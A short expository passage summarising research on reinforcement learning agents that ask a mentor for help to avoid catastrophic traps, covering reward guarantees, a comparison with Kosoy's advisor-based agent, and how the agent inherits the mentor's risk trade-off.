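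The same paper extends the guarantee from survival to reward. In environments with traps and infinitely many states, the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's. The proof treats certain transition probabilities as chances of avoiding catastrophe. Since the agent never observes a reward, its behaviour can't depend on which outcomes count as catastrophic, and the survival guarantee holds for all of them at once. The agent's average reward need not approach the best possible, whereas Kosoy's agent can outperform an advisor who only sometimes acts well. But Kosoy's guarantee covers only finitely many states, and an agent in such an environment could eventually ask about every one.

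Plaut and colleagues treat the loss of reward and the number of questions as separate objectives, because they see no clear way to choose an exchange rate between them. The mentor in effect chooses the penalty for a catastrophe, because the agent learns the mentor's trade-off between reward and catastrophe. For example, if the mentor takes the fast route whenever the risk of a fall is below one in a million, the agent learns to do the same.
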